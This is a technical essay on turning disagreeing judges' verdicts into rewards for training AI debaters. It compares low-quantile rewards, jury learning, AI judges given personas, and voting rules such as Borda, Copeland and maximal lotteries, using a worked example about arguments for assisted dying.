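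Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, drop the assumption that scores follow a normal curve. Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score for a response. Repeating this many times gives a sample of scores whose distribution can have any shape. The distributions had more peaks for responses on which repeated human annotations disagreed more. Scoring responses by a lower confidence bound, which also penalises spread, improved the model's decisions, and language models trained on the new rewards performed better. The paper also lists several designs that came between the normal curve and diffusion, including models that predict a fixed set of quantiles, which can come out in the wrong order.

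### A 10th-percentile reward for P and Q

A low quantile is useless when applied directly to yes-or-no votes. More than 10% of judges reject each of P, Q and R, so the 10th percentile of the votes is 0 for all three and the debater can't learn which is better. The reward needs a finer score from each judge, such as a stated confidence or a predicted probability of acceptance. Suppose each judge's score is the acceptance rate of the judge's group. The table adds a fourth argument, Q+, which matches P in group 1 and Q in group 2. The last column shows the result of fitting a normal curve to the scores, as a mean-and-variance model would.

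| Argument | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | 10th percentile | 10th percentile of a normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.59 | 0.575 | 0.574 |
| R | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.52 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| Q+ | 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.80 | 0.575 | 0.565 |

Q now beats P by a wide margin, and it also beats the cautious argument R, so this reward doesn't simply favour the argument that divides judges least. It handles Q+ less well. Under the true 10th percentile, Q+ ties with Q, so the debater gains nothing from winning over another 21 judges in group 1. The normal curve ranks Q+ below Q, although no group likes it less, because higher scores in group 1 widen the curve in both directions and so imply more very low scores. Ge and colleagues define a related objective that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. With this objective,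 Q overtakes P once the multiple exceeds about 0.05, but a multiple above about 1.2 again ranks Q above Q+.

The choice of quantile determines how small a minority can keep the reward low. At the 10th percentile, group 2 determines P's reward because it makes up 40% of the panel. If it had only nine members among 100 judges, P would earn 0.95 despite their verdicts. With the median, group 2's low scores have no effect even at its present size. A low quantile is also risky, because if more than a tenth of the judges reject every argument for assisted dying, the 10th percentile stays near 0 whatever the debater writes.

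### Disagreement, noise and the model's own uncertainty

The conclusions in the last table hold only if the spread reflects real disagreement. A wide distribution can also come from judges who answer inconsistently, or from a reward model that has seen too few similar arguments to predict the verdicts. Statisticians call uncertainty from too little data epistemic and uncertainty from randomness in the data aleatoric. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that where this randomness appears depends on the modelling assumption. In the Bradley–Terry model, the label is random but the reward is not, while a normal distribution over rewards makes the reward itself random.

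More data should reduce the model's own uncertainty, but Siththaranjan and colleagues intend their distributions to stay wide even with infinite data, because hidden context remains. Their definition of hidden context also covers random errors by a single annotator, so σ mixes noise with disagreement by design. To stabilise training of the categorical version, they added a small bonus for spreading probability over more scores, which is another source of spread.

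Later work doesn't always separate these sources. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a distribution's variance as a measure of the model's confidence, but also describes the distribution as capturing conflicting human judgments. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is more careful. It does not assume that its fitted scale recovers annotation noise, since disagreement may also come from an underspecified task or from people wanting different things.

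A similar ambiguity arises when an AI judge states its confidence. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to predict the share of people who would prefer a response. When such a judge answers 60%, it may be certain that 60% of people would prefer the response, or it may be guessing. Telling these apart would require a distribution over the percentage itself. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) also rewards a model for stating a confidence that matches the split among human annotators. A panel of such judges could give a useful estimate of the vote share, but their confidence would be a poor indicator of whether they had misunderstood a debate.

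The source of the spread affects what debaters learn from a low-quantile reward. If the verdicts spread because the reward model was trained on few similar arguments, the reward penalises unfamiliar arguments and debaters learn to repeat common ones. If they spread because judges are inconsistent, the reward penalises arguments that are hard to follow, which may include the most careful ones. A developer can check for the first problem by collecting more verdicts on similar arguments, and for the second by having the same judges assess the same arguments again.

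Neither check distinguishes a difference in values from a consistent mistake. Saravanan and colleagues say they do not treat all persistent disagreement as legitimate pluralism, but in their formula a judge who makes the same factual mistake every time counts as much as one who objects on principle.

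## How does jury learning decide whose verdicts count?

In jury learning, the developer chooses in advance whose verdicts count, by specifying which groups sit on a jury and how many seats each one gets. A reward based on a low quantile instead protects whichever judges like an argument least. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as an alternative to majority labels for deciding which online comments are toxic.

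### From individual labels to a jury's verdict

Jury learning starts from a dataset that links every label to the person who gave it. Gordon and colleagues used an existing set of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters had also stated their race, gender, age, education and political affiliation, among other things. When the researchers counted any rating of 1 or more as toxic, raters disagreed 35.9% of the time.

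A model then learns to predict how each of these people would rate an unrated comment. Its design resembles that of recommender systems that predict what a viewer will think of a film. It represents the comment's text, the individual rater and the rater's groups as separate lists of numbers, and learns how to combine them. The group numbers help when a rater has left few ratings, and the individual numbers capture how that rater differs from the rest of the group.

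Next, the developer allots the seats, 12 by default, using any characteristic in the dataset. A jury might have six women and six men, with three seats for each of four racial groups. For each seat, the program picks a random person who fits the description and predicts that person's rating. It averages the 12 predictions, repeats the process 100 times with new draws, and reports the median of the 100 averages. This "median of means" limits the influence of an odd draw or a few badly predicted jurors, but it can't correct an error shared by most of the predictions. The program also shows what share of the sampled juries would have decided each way. The people whose ratings are predicted never see the new comment, and the simulated jurors do not deliberate.

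On comments held out from training, the jury model's predictions differed from an individual's real rating by 0.61 points on average. The error was 0.90 for a standard classifier, which gives one answer per comment. A version of the jury model that was given each rater's groups but not the rater's identity had an error of 0.81, so group membership accounts for only about a third of the improvement. The standard classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than others, with an error of 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for the jury model. In a test of whole juries, using 550 sets of ten people who had rated the same comment, the jury model's predicted average differed from the real one by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

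Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyse 16 of the results. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times their share in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times theirs. Replacing the standard classifier with the moderators' juries reversed 13.6% of decisions on average. The reversals tended to fall on divisive comments, where random pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments. Because the comparison changed both the model and the mix of jurors, it doesn't show how many decisions the change in jurors alone would have reversed.

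### Can a model predict a particular judge?

Later results are more mixed. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, rebuilt jury learning with a newer language model and compared it with other methods on five datasets. Jury learning often came second but did much worse on toxicity, the task for which Gordon and colleagues had designed it. One possible reason is that the training and test sets for toxicity shared only 40% of their raters, against 85% or more for the other datasets, so the model had no training data on many of the raters whose verdicts it had to predict.

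Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation more directly in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings of qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for raters it had seen in training. Giving it the rater's ID number improved them much more, and adding the demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. Neither helped with new raters. The demographics had worked mainly for raters with an unusual combination of traits, which identified them almost as well as an ID would.

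Jury learning is meant to give seats to dissenters, but it may also be least accurate at predicting their votes. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for people who disagreed more with others about the same texts. Squared error rose by about 2.5% of the scale's squared range for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. The number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference, but the study is correlational, so more data might still help with a particular dissenter.

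*Whose Values?* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned to judge which values a social media post expresses, came closer to the average human rating than a randomly chosen person did (a mean error of 0.763 against 1.113). The researchers intended this result, since they had trained the model on consensus labels. But such a model would be a poor substitute for a judge who usually disagrees with the majority.

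None of these four studies predicted verdicts on debates. In debate training, the arguments would also change as the debaters learned, so a model fitted to early verdicts could mispredict later ones.

### AI judges with personas

A cheaper method uses no data on individuals and instead gives an AI judge a persona to imitate. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models' ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with human ratings. Without a persona, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people, so leaving the persona out does not make a judge neutral. Adding one helped nearly all the base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions. Among instruction-tuned models, a persona brought the ratings closer to those of White people and men, and further from those of Black people, Asian people and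 women.

These models appear to apply stereotypes. Black raters scored offensiveness 0.052 above the overall human mean on a scale from 0 to 1, but instructing a model to answer as a Black person raised its scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost identical to the overall mean, but instructing a model to answer as a woman raised its scores by 0.039.

Demographic personas may make hardly any difference to moral judgments. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found little variation in models' answers when prompts specified an age, a gender and whether the person was a student. The study adds that further responses from one model are repeated samples of one system, not additional respondents. A jury of 12 personas played by the same model would also share many of that model's errors.

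Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried fuller personas in debates about COVID-19. They gave GPT-4o the demographics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges and had it judge the same claims. After a debate, it agreed with the human judge 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% without a persona. The AI judge with personas was more accurate than the humans, at 78.5% against 70.1%, when the debaters knew the persona, which is a real gain on factual claims. But on a moral question with no answer key, a persona is useful only if it reproduces a group's verdicts, and these personas did that no better than the plain model.

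AI judges can also hold an assigned belief too firmly. In a 2026 study of judges' prior beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about a scientific topic. It chose the right answer to specific questions on that topic 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% afterwards. Under the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. If the personas in group 2 rarely change their verdicts, a debater gains nothing by trying to persuade them, and seating them on the jury serves no purpose.

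Leaving out the assigned belief doesn't produce an open-minded judge either. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on moral dilemmas, political controversies and other questions that divide people. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly but much more likely to take a side as judges, even though the prompt allowed a tie. When judging debates, they tended to keep their initial stance whichever models were debating. On this evidence, it is safer to fill a jury with real people from each group than with personas, and predicted votes are most credible for people with a record of past verdicts.

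### Turning a jury into a debate reward

The simplest reward is the average vote of a jury with half its seats given to each group. As on the earlier panel with four judges from each group, Q then leads P, by 0.588 to 0.525. Because this only changes the weights in the average, a debater can still make up for losing most of group 2 by winning nearly all of group 1. P would overtake Q again if its acceptance rate in group 2 rose from 10% to 23%.

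Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change in the division of jury seats that would reverse a decision, which is a useful check on such a reward. On a jury of 12, moving one seat from group 1 to group 2 lowers P's expected share of the votes from 0.525 to 0.454, so P loses its expected majority. Q keeps an expected majority however the seats are divided.

A supermajority makes more difference than the new weights do. Suppose the jury has six members from each group and a debater needs eight votes to win. Even if P wins over all six jurors from group 1, it is still two votes short. Its chance of winning is easy to calculate if each juror is an independent draw from a large group with the acceptance rates above:

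- All six jurors from group 1 accept P with probability 0.95⁶ = 0.735.
- At least two of the six from group 2 accept it with probability 1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.114.
- Both happen with probability 0.735 × 0.114 = 0.084.
- Five votes from group 1 and at least three from group 2 add 0.004, and the other combinations add almost nothing, for a total of about 0.088.

Q can reach eight votes in more ways. The most likely are four votes from group 1 with at least four from group 2 (0.153), and five from group 1 with at least three from group 2 (0.146). The total probability across all combinations is 0.403. The next table compares this jury with one that seats the groups roughly in proportion to their size, and with juries that need only a bare majority.

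| Seats (group 1 / group 2) | Votes needed | P wins | Q wins | R wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 / 5 | 7 | 81% | 64% | 44% |
| 7 / 5 | 8 | 31% | 41% | 24% |
| 6 / 6 | 7 | 37% | 63% | 44% |
| 6 / 6 | 8 | 9% | 40% | 24% |

The decision rule matters as well as the seating. Either equal seats or the eight-vote requirement alone puts Q ahead of P, and with both, Q wins more than four times as often as P. The balanced jury also handles Q+, which matches P in group 1 and Q in group 2, better than the 10th-percentile reward did. Q+ wins eight votes on 89% of juries, so a debater that already has Q still gains by persuading more of group 1.

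Gordon and colleagues' median works badly with this rule. Fewer than half of the sampled juries give eight votes to P, Q or R, so the median verdict would nearly always be a loss for each of them, and the debater would learn nothing from comparing them. Using the share of sampled juries that the debater wins as the reward avoids this. With real judges, an argument might face only one jury and earn either 1 or 0, which is noisy. About 13 juries per argument, or 156 judges, would still make the gap between P and Q twice its standard error. If the reward were the average vote on the same balanced juries, this would take about 27 judges.

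A stricter requirement isn't always better. If a debater needed ten votes, Q would win 7% of juries and P about 0.1%, so most real juries would return a reward of 0 for both. Eight votes also don't show that each group accepts the argument, since two of the six jurors from the less friendly group can be enough. Giving each group a veto would be a stricter test of that. The developer also has to decide how to score a hung jury. If both debaters need eight votes, 89% of juries judging P would give neither side enough.

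### Who belongs to which group

A developer has to define the two groups before doing the calculation. Demographics are the obvious starting point because they are easy to collect and outsiders can check whether a jury has the promised mix. But they tend to be weak predictors of how an individual will judge. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found that demographics generally added little to predictions of people's ratings, except in a survey of US opinions where political affiliation was highly informative. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports that models that predicted jurors' leanings from attitudes alone did as well as models that also used race and gender.

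Some evidence does favor using demographics. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts on other people's conduct from what the users had written about themselves. Demographics were the most useful kind of self-description, but five of a user's past comments on similar cases worked better still. A developer can also have reasons unrelated to prediction for seating a demographic group. Most of the moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study gave extra seats to the groups that the comments attacked. On assisted dying, a developer might reserve seats for disabled people because the law would affect them, whatever their views.

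Asking judges about their moral views gets closer to what they disagree about. In the example, asking whether people have the right to end their own lives could separate the two groups. Sorensen and colleagues used a fuller description called a value profile. A language model reads a person's past ratings and writes a short account of the values that seem to explain them. The best profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Because profiles are written in plain language, a judge could read one and object to it. Judges who are asked directly about their views can misstate them to gain influence, as they can when asked about their stakes.

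Debate researchers have grouped judges by their prior beliefs about the topic. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Groups chosen this way are likely to disagree about the topic, but the developer must repeat the screening for every topic. General beliefs can also predict particular verdicts poorly. Before any debate, the sceptics judged 62.0% of the specific claims correctly, close to the mainstream group's 64.2%.

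A developer can also group people by their past verdicts. Sorensen and colleagues' method starts with 100 value profiles and measures how well each one predicts each person's earlier ratings. It then picks a few profiles that together predict everyone's ratings best, and assigns each person to the one that fits. People don't need to have rated the same texts, so judges who saw different debates could still end up in the same group. On the US opinion survey and on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, two groups kept more than half of the useful information about individuals. On a broad collection of moral judgments, even eight groups kept much less. Either the method missed the right groups or moral disagreement doesn't reduce to a few groups, in which case a jury with two blocs of six would misrepresent it.

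Whoever chooses the jury has a lot of influence over what the debaters learn. Gordon and colleagues leave that choice to the developer and admit that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let affected people test alternatives and challenge the selection, much as lawyers in a US court can object to the removal of a juror. These measures make a biased jury easier to notice but don't establish what a fair one would be. The jury's composition can also vary by topic, so the developer can choose differently for each kind of question.

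Some judges will fit no group. Suppose that ten of the 100 judges had no settled view on the right to end one's life. A jury with six seats for each side would exclude them, although they may be the judges most open to a good argument. The developer could reserve seats for them or fill a few seats at random from the whole population. Labelling a seat "Other" can cause confusion. Gordon and colleagues had to drop two moderators' juries because the moderators had used "Other" to mean anyone at all, while in the software it meant people who had described themselves that way. The software also doesn't allow seats for a group with too few people in the dataset to sample from.

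Members of the same group also disagree with each other, which is why Gordon and colleagues model individuals and draw new jurors each time. Random draws prevent one person from speaking for a whole group, but they don't protect a minority within it. Suppose group 2 consists of 30 judges who object to assisted dying on religious grounds and ten who fear for disabled patients, and all 23 of its votes for Q come from the religious judges. Q's acceptance rate in group 2 is still 57.5%, although none of the ten accepts it. The ten would hold one or two of the group's six seats on a typical jury, too few to stop Q from reaching eight votes. Giving them their own group would protect them, but every further split leaves fewer judges in each group, which makes its acceptance rate harder to estimate.

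## Which voting rules favour the broadly acceptable argument when several compete?

The low quantile needed a graded score from each judge to reward Q above P, and the balanced jury needed group labels. A developer might need neither if judges rank the arguments instead. Debate training often samples several arguments for the same turn, so judges can rank those. With three or more options, May's theorem no longer singles out majority rule, and rules that treat every judge alike can choose different winners.

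Suppose the judges within each group rank the three arguments for allowing assisted dying in the same order. The 60 judges in group 1 rank P first, then Q, then R. The 40 judges in group 2 rank Q first, then R, then P. These rankings are invented, like the rest of the example, and match each group's acceptance rates given earlier. P beats both Q and R by 60 votes to 40, and all 100 judges prefer Q to R.

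### Three rules, two winners

Copeland's rule picks the option that beats the most rivals in head-to-head majority votes. P beats two, Q beats one and R beats none, so P wins. An option that beats every rival head-to-head is a Condorcet winner.

The Borda count gives an option one point each time a judge ranks it above a rival. P gets two points from each judge in group 1 and none from group 2, for a total of 120. Q gets 60 points from group 1 and 80 from group 2, and its total of 140 is the highest.

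Maximal lotteries give each argument a probability of being chosen instead of picking a single winner. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each name an argument, and a player's payoff is the share of judges who prefer that player's argument minus the share who prefer the opponent's. A maximal lottery is a random strategy that at least breaks even, on average, against any opponent. On this panel it puts all its probability on P, because P ties with itself and beats every other argument.

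| Rule | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland (rivals beaten) | 2 | 1 | 0 | P |
| Maximal lotteries (probability) | 100% | 0% | 0% | P |
| Borda (points) | 120 | 140 | 40 | Q |

Borda gives a different result because it counts how far apart the arguments are ranked. Each judge in group 2 ranks Q two places above P, which adds two points to Q's lead, while each judge in group 1 ranks P one place above Q, which subtracts one. Q therefore wins if group 2 is more than half the size of group 1, or equivalently if group 1 makes up less than two thirds of the judges. With 70 judges in group 1 and 30 in group 2, P would win by 140 points to 130.

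Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, and mention a long-standing criticism that it rewards bland answers. R is the blandest of these arguments, and it does badly only because the judges see Q on the same list.

### What common training methods compute

Few developers set out to count Borda points, but the usual way of training a reward model has the same effect. A Bradley–Terry model gives each argument y a score r(y) and predicts that y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the link to Borda that Siththaranjan and colleagues described. At the best fit, a small change to one argument's score can't reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is zero. This gives one equation for each argument y:

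average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of judges who prefer y to z.

The right-hand side is y's average win rate, which is its Borda count on a different scale. Since the left-hand side increases with r(y), an argument with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Fitting the model to the example gives scores of 0 for R, 1.24 for P and 1.55 for Q. These scores predict that 58% of judges prefer Q to P, but 60% actually prefer P. Three scores can't reproduce all three vote shares, so the best fit matches the average win rates instead.

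Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label, treating the minority's votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted model then follows Copeland's rule. P's win over Q and Q's win over R now both count as 100 to 0, so P comes first, and the debater learns a different argument than it would have from the full votes.

Social choice theorists often treat Borda's failure to choose the Condorcet winner as a defect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes training losses that approximate rules without this defect. On this panel, such a rule would choose P instead of Q.

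Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score. Two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and each copy's reward is the share of judges who prefer its answer. The goal of training is an equilibrium, a way of answering that no alternative beats on average. Without further constraints, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery, so the debater would learn P. The set-up resembles debate, except that the two copies write competing arguments for the same side.

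In practice, training also penalises a model for drifting from its starting point, and a strong enough penalty can change the result. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) gives a formula for the equilibrium with this penalty. If the starting model writes P, Q and R equally often, the formula implies that the most common argument is Q when the penalty's weight is above about 0.43 and P when it is below. At a weight of about 0.43, the debater still writes R a fifth of the time, so it has hardly learned anything. The researchers who introduced Nash learning reported results with a weight of 0.008, at which the debater would almost always write P.

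### Condorcet cycles

Nash learning has a clearer advantage when no argument beats all the others. Suppose 25 of the judges in group 1 switch to ranking R first, P second and Q third. Now 60 judges prefer P to Q, 75 prefer Q to R, and 65 prefer R to P. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each judge's ranking is consistent. Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. Borda still chooses Q, with 115 points against 95 for P and 90 for R. The maximal lottery chooses P 50% of the time, Q 30% and R 20%, so the debater would keep all three arguments.

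No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, in which answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show this in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* with an example where each win has probability 2/3. A Bradley–Terry model would require a score difference of log 2 for each win, or 3 log 2 in total. But the three differences must sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

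Dong and colleagues also prove that describing each answer in more detail has mixed effects on a reward model. A model with crude features can't distinguish some answers that judges rate differently. Finer features let it distinguish them, but also expose more cycles that its scores can't fit. In experiments on jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. A reward model that can't tell P from R would hide the cycle above, but only by giving both arguments the same score.

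### How the list of arguments changes the Borda winner

Q wins under Borda only because the judges also rank R, an argument that nobody in the original example puts first. If the judges compare only P and Q, Borda is the same as majority rule and P wins by 60 points to 40. Group 2 can show how far apart it thinks Q and P are only by ranking R between them.

This matters in training because the debater writes the arguments on the list. Suppose a fraction r of the sampled arguments are R and the rest are any mix of P and Q. Against R, Q wins all the votes and P wins 60%, so Q leads by 40 percentage points. If a tie counts as half a win, Q does 10 points worse than P against either P or Q. Q's average win rate is higher than P's only if 0.4r is greater than 0.1(1 − r), that is, if r is above 20%.

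When the three arguments are equally common, Q wins 70% of its comparisons with the other two, P wins 60% and R wins 20%. Training on these rewards makes R rarer. Once R falls below a fifth of the samples, new rankings favour P, as does a reward model refitted to them. Borda's preference for Q, the cross-group argument, may therefore last only early in training. Comparing each new argument with a fixed list would prevent this drift, but whoever writes the list would have a lot of influence over the winner.

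Near-copies cause a similar problem. A debater that has learned P will write it in many slightly different ways. Suppose the list includes P′, a rewording of P that every judge ranks just below P. P now wins with 220 Borda points, against 180 for Q, 120 for P′ and 80 for R. Adding P′ lowers the share of judges that group 1 needs for P to win from two thirds to any majority. Copying Q in the same way would help Q. Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries choose P with or without these copies.

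Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose giving less weight to arguments that resemble others on the list. They represent each text as a point in a space of numerical features. An argument's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other argument, so near-copies split the weight that one of them would have had alone. The training loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both arguments. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a sufficiently close copy then barely changes the scores, which is not true of the standard method.

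In another test of the method, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, adding near-copies to the data changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. The weighted loss gave roughly the same scores with and without the copies.

The proof assumes that people choose between near-copies almost at random, and the result for P and Q depends on this. Suppose P, Q and R started with a third of the weight each, so that P and P′ now have a sixth each. If judges split evenly between P and P′, the weighted average win rates are 0.57 for P and 0.63 for Q, the same as without the copy. If every judge prefers P to P′, P's win rate rises to 0.65 and P wins despite the reweighting. P overtakes Q once more than 90% of judges prefer P to P′, which could happen if the rewording introduces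 a small but obvious flaw.

The method also depends on how the features measure similarity. P and Q both argue for assisted dying and may share much of their vocabulary. If the features reflect topic more than reasoning, the method could treat P and Q as near-copies.

### When a reward model overrules every judge

Copeland's rule and Borda both rank Q above R, as every judge does. A rule that always respects such agreement satisfies unanimity, also called Pareto optimality. A Bradley–Terry model also satisfies it if each argument can have its own score, because its ranking then matches Borda's. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so changing the weight of one feature changes many scores. Halpern and colleagues describe an earlier proof that such a model, if its formula is linear, can score an argument below one that every judge likes less.

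Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible formulas, whether these are polynomials of any fixed degree or neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more.

An example with a single judge illustrates the cause. In one version, three arguments have the feature values (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.05, 0.05). The judge gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. The arguments therefore score 0.5, 0 and 0.025, and the third narrowly beats the second. The reward model can use any two weights whose squares add up to 1. It reduces its loss most by separating the first argument from the other two, so it puts nearly all its weight on the first feature. The third argument then scores about −0.05, below the second argument's 0. When several judges disagree,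 the model doesn't need an explicit limit on its weights, because large weights increase the loss on the verdicts of whichever judges they contradict.

Changing the data can help where a more flexible model does not. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space equally, the feature differences between compared arguments all have the same length, and at least two judges have different views. A developer can rescale the differences to the same length, but covering every direction equally is harder in debate training, where the comparisons come from whatever the debater currently writes. Even when all these conditions hold, the model can contradict a majority.

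Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often such reversals happen. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. For each question, five people had ranked four statements. They fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model to 500 questions at a time and checked its scores against the same rankings. The model reversed 2.2% of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and 22.7% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed.

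Their alternative method adds a separate correction to each statement's score from the linear formula. The corrected scores must respect unanimous and majority preferences as far as cycles allow, and the method keeps both the corrections and the linear formula's errors small. Only the linear formula can score new text, so the researchers tested it without the corrections. It reversed 0.4% of unanimous pairs and 1.7% of the other majority pairs.

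These results are encouraging for unanimity, but the method also requires P to score above Q, because 60 of the 100 judges prefer P. A developer who wanted to reward cross-group persuasion could keep the constraints for pairs on which the judges are unanimous and drop those for pairs on which only a majority agrees. That would keep Q above R while leaving the order of P and Q open.

### How much satisfaction can a rule lose?

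Voting rules can also be compared by how satisfied the judges are, on average, with the arguments the rules select. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each judge assigns every option a utility between 0 and 1. A judge picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where u is the judge's utility and β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. When β is 5, a judge who values one argument at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves.

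If each judge makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For β = 5, the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee is about 2.5, so in the worst case even the best rule achieves only 39% of the possible utility. Maximal lotteries match this bound given enough comparisons. Borda's distortion is at least about β when β is large, twice this bound, and at most proportional to β². The gap widens when training penalises drift from a starting model, because Nash learning keeps its guarantee while the distortion of standard reward-model training can grow exponentially with β.

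These results favour a rule that chooses P in the example, but they concern the worst case, and rankings alone don't show whether P or Q gives more satisfaction here. Consider two populations with the same rankings:

- In the first, group 1 values P at 1 and Q at 0.9, while group 2 values P at 0 and Q at 1. The average is 0.60 for P and 0.94 for Q.
- In the second, group 1 values P at 1 and Q at 0.1, while group 2 values P at 0 and Q at 0.2. The average is again 0.60 for P, but only 0.14 for Q.

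If judges always choose the argument they value more, these two populations cast the same votes, so no rule can distinguish them. Under the noisy choices that Gölz and colleagues assume, the votes differ. With β = 5, 38% of judges would choose P over Q in the first population and 70% in the second, so the majority would choose the better argument both times. Judges who barely prefer P often pick Q by chance, so the vote shares reflect how weak their preference is. The guarantee for maximal lotteries depends on this kind of noise, so it would offer little reassurance about a panel of people with firm moral views, who give the same answer whether the difference seems small or large to them.

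The average can also be high while one group is dissatisfied. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap. Their method learns a different mix of answers for each combination of group memberships. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

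The method requires each person's group memberships during training and afterwards, and it improves satisfaction by giving people different answers. In the example, each group could read its favourite argument, P for group 1 and Q for group 2, but the debater would then have no reason to look for one that persuades both. The method also doesn't fit a panel whose members all read the same debate.

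### Proportional methods

Borda and maximal lotteries can both switch completely from one argument to another when a few judges change their minds. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that when two options have almost equal support, standard reward-model training and Nash learning, both without a drift penalty, always produce the slightly more popular one. They propose that an option's probability should be at least roughly in proportion to the share of people who rank it first.

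Choosing a judge at random and using that judge's favourite would achieve this exactly, producing P 60% of the time and Q 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues show that pairwise votes don't always reveal how many people rank each option first, so their method finds which shares are consistent with the votes and stays close to those. In this example the votes do reveal it. A judge who ranks an argument first also prefers it to every rival, so at most 60 judges can rank P first, at most 40 can rank Q first, and none can rank R first. These limits add up to 100, the total number of judges, so each must be the true number.

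A proportional reward would stop P from displacing Q, but it doesn't reward broad acceptability. Only first choices count towards the guarantee, so Q's guaranteed share is the same whether group 1 ranks it second or last. An argument that all 100 judges ranked second would have no guaranteed share.

### Judges who misreport their rankings

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the link to Borda gives annotators a reason to misstate their preferences. On this panel, group 1 can make P win by falsely ranking Q last. Each judge who swaps Q and R takes one point from Q, so 21 of the 60 judges are enough. If group 2 expects all of group 1 to do this, it can respond by ranking R first, since it prefers R to P.

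| Group 1 reports | Group 2 reports | P | Q | R | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R (honest) | Q, R, P (honest) | 120 | 140 | 40 | Q |
| P, R, Q | Q, R, P (honest) | 120 | 80 | 100 | P |
| P, R, Q | R, Q, P | 120 | 40 | 140 | R |

In the last row, the debater learns R even though all 100 judges think Q is better. Group 1 would then do better by returning to its honest ranking, so each group has to guess the other's move to choose its own best one.

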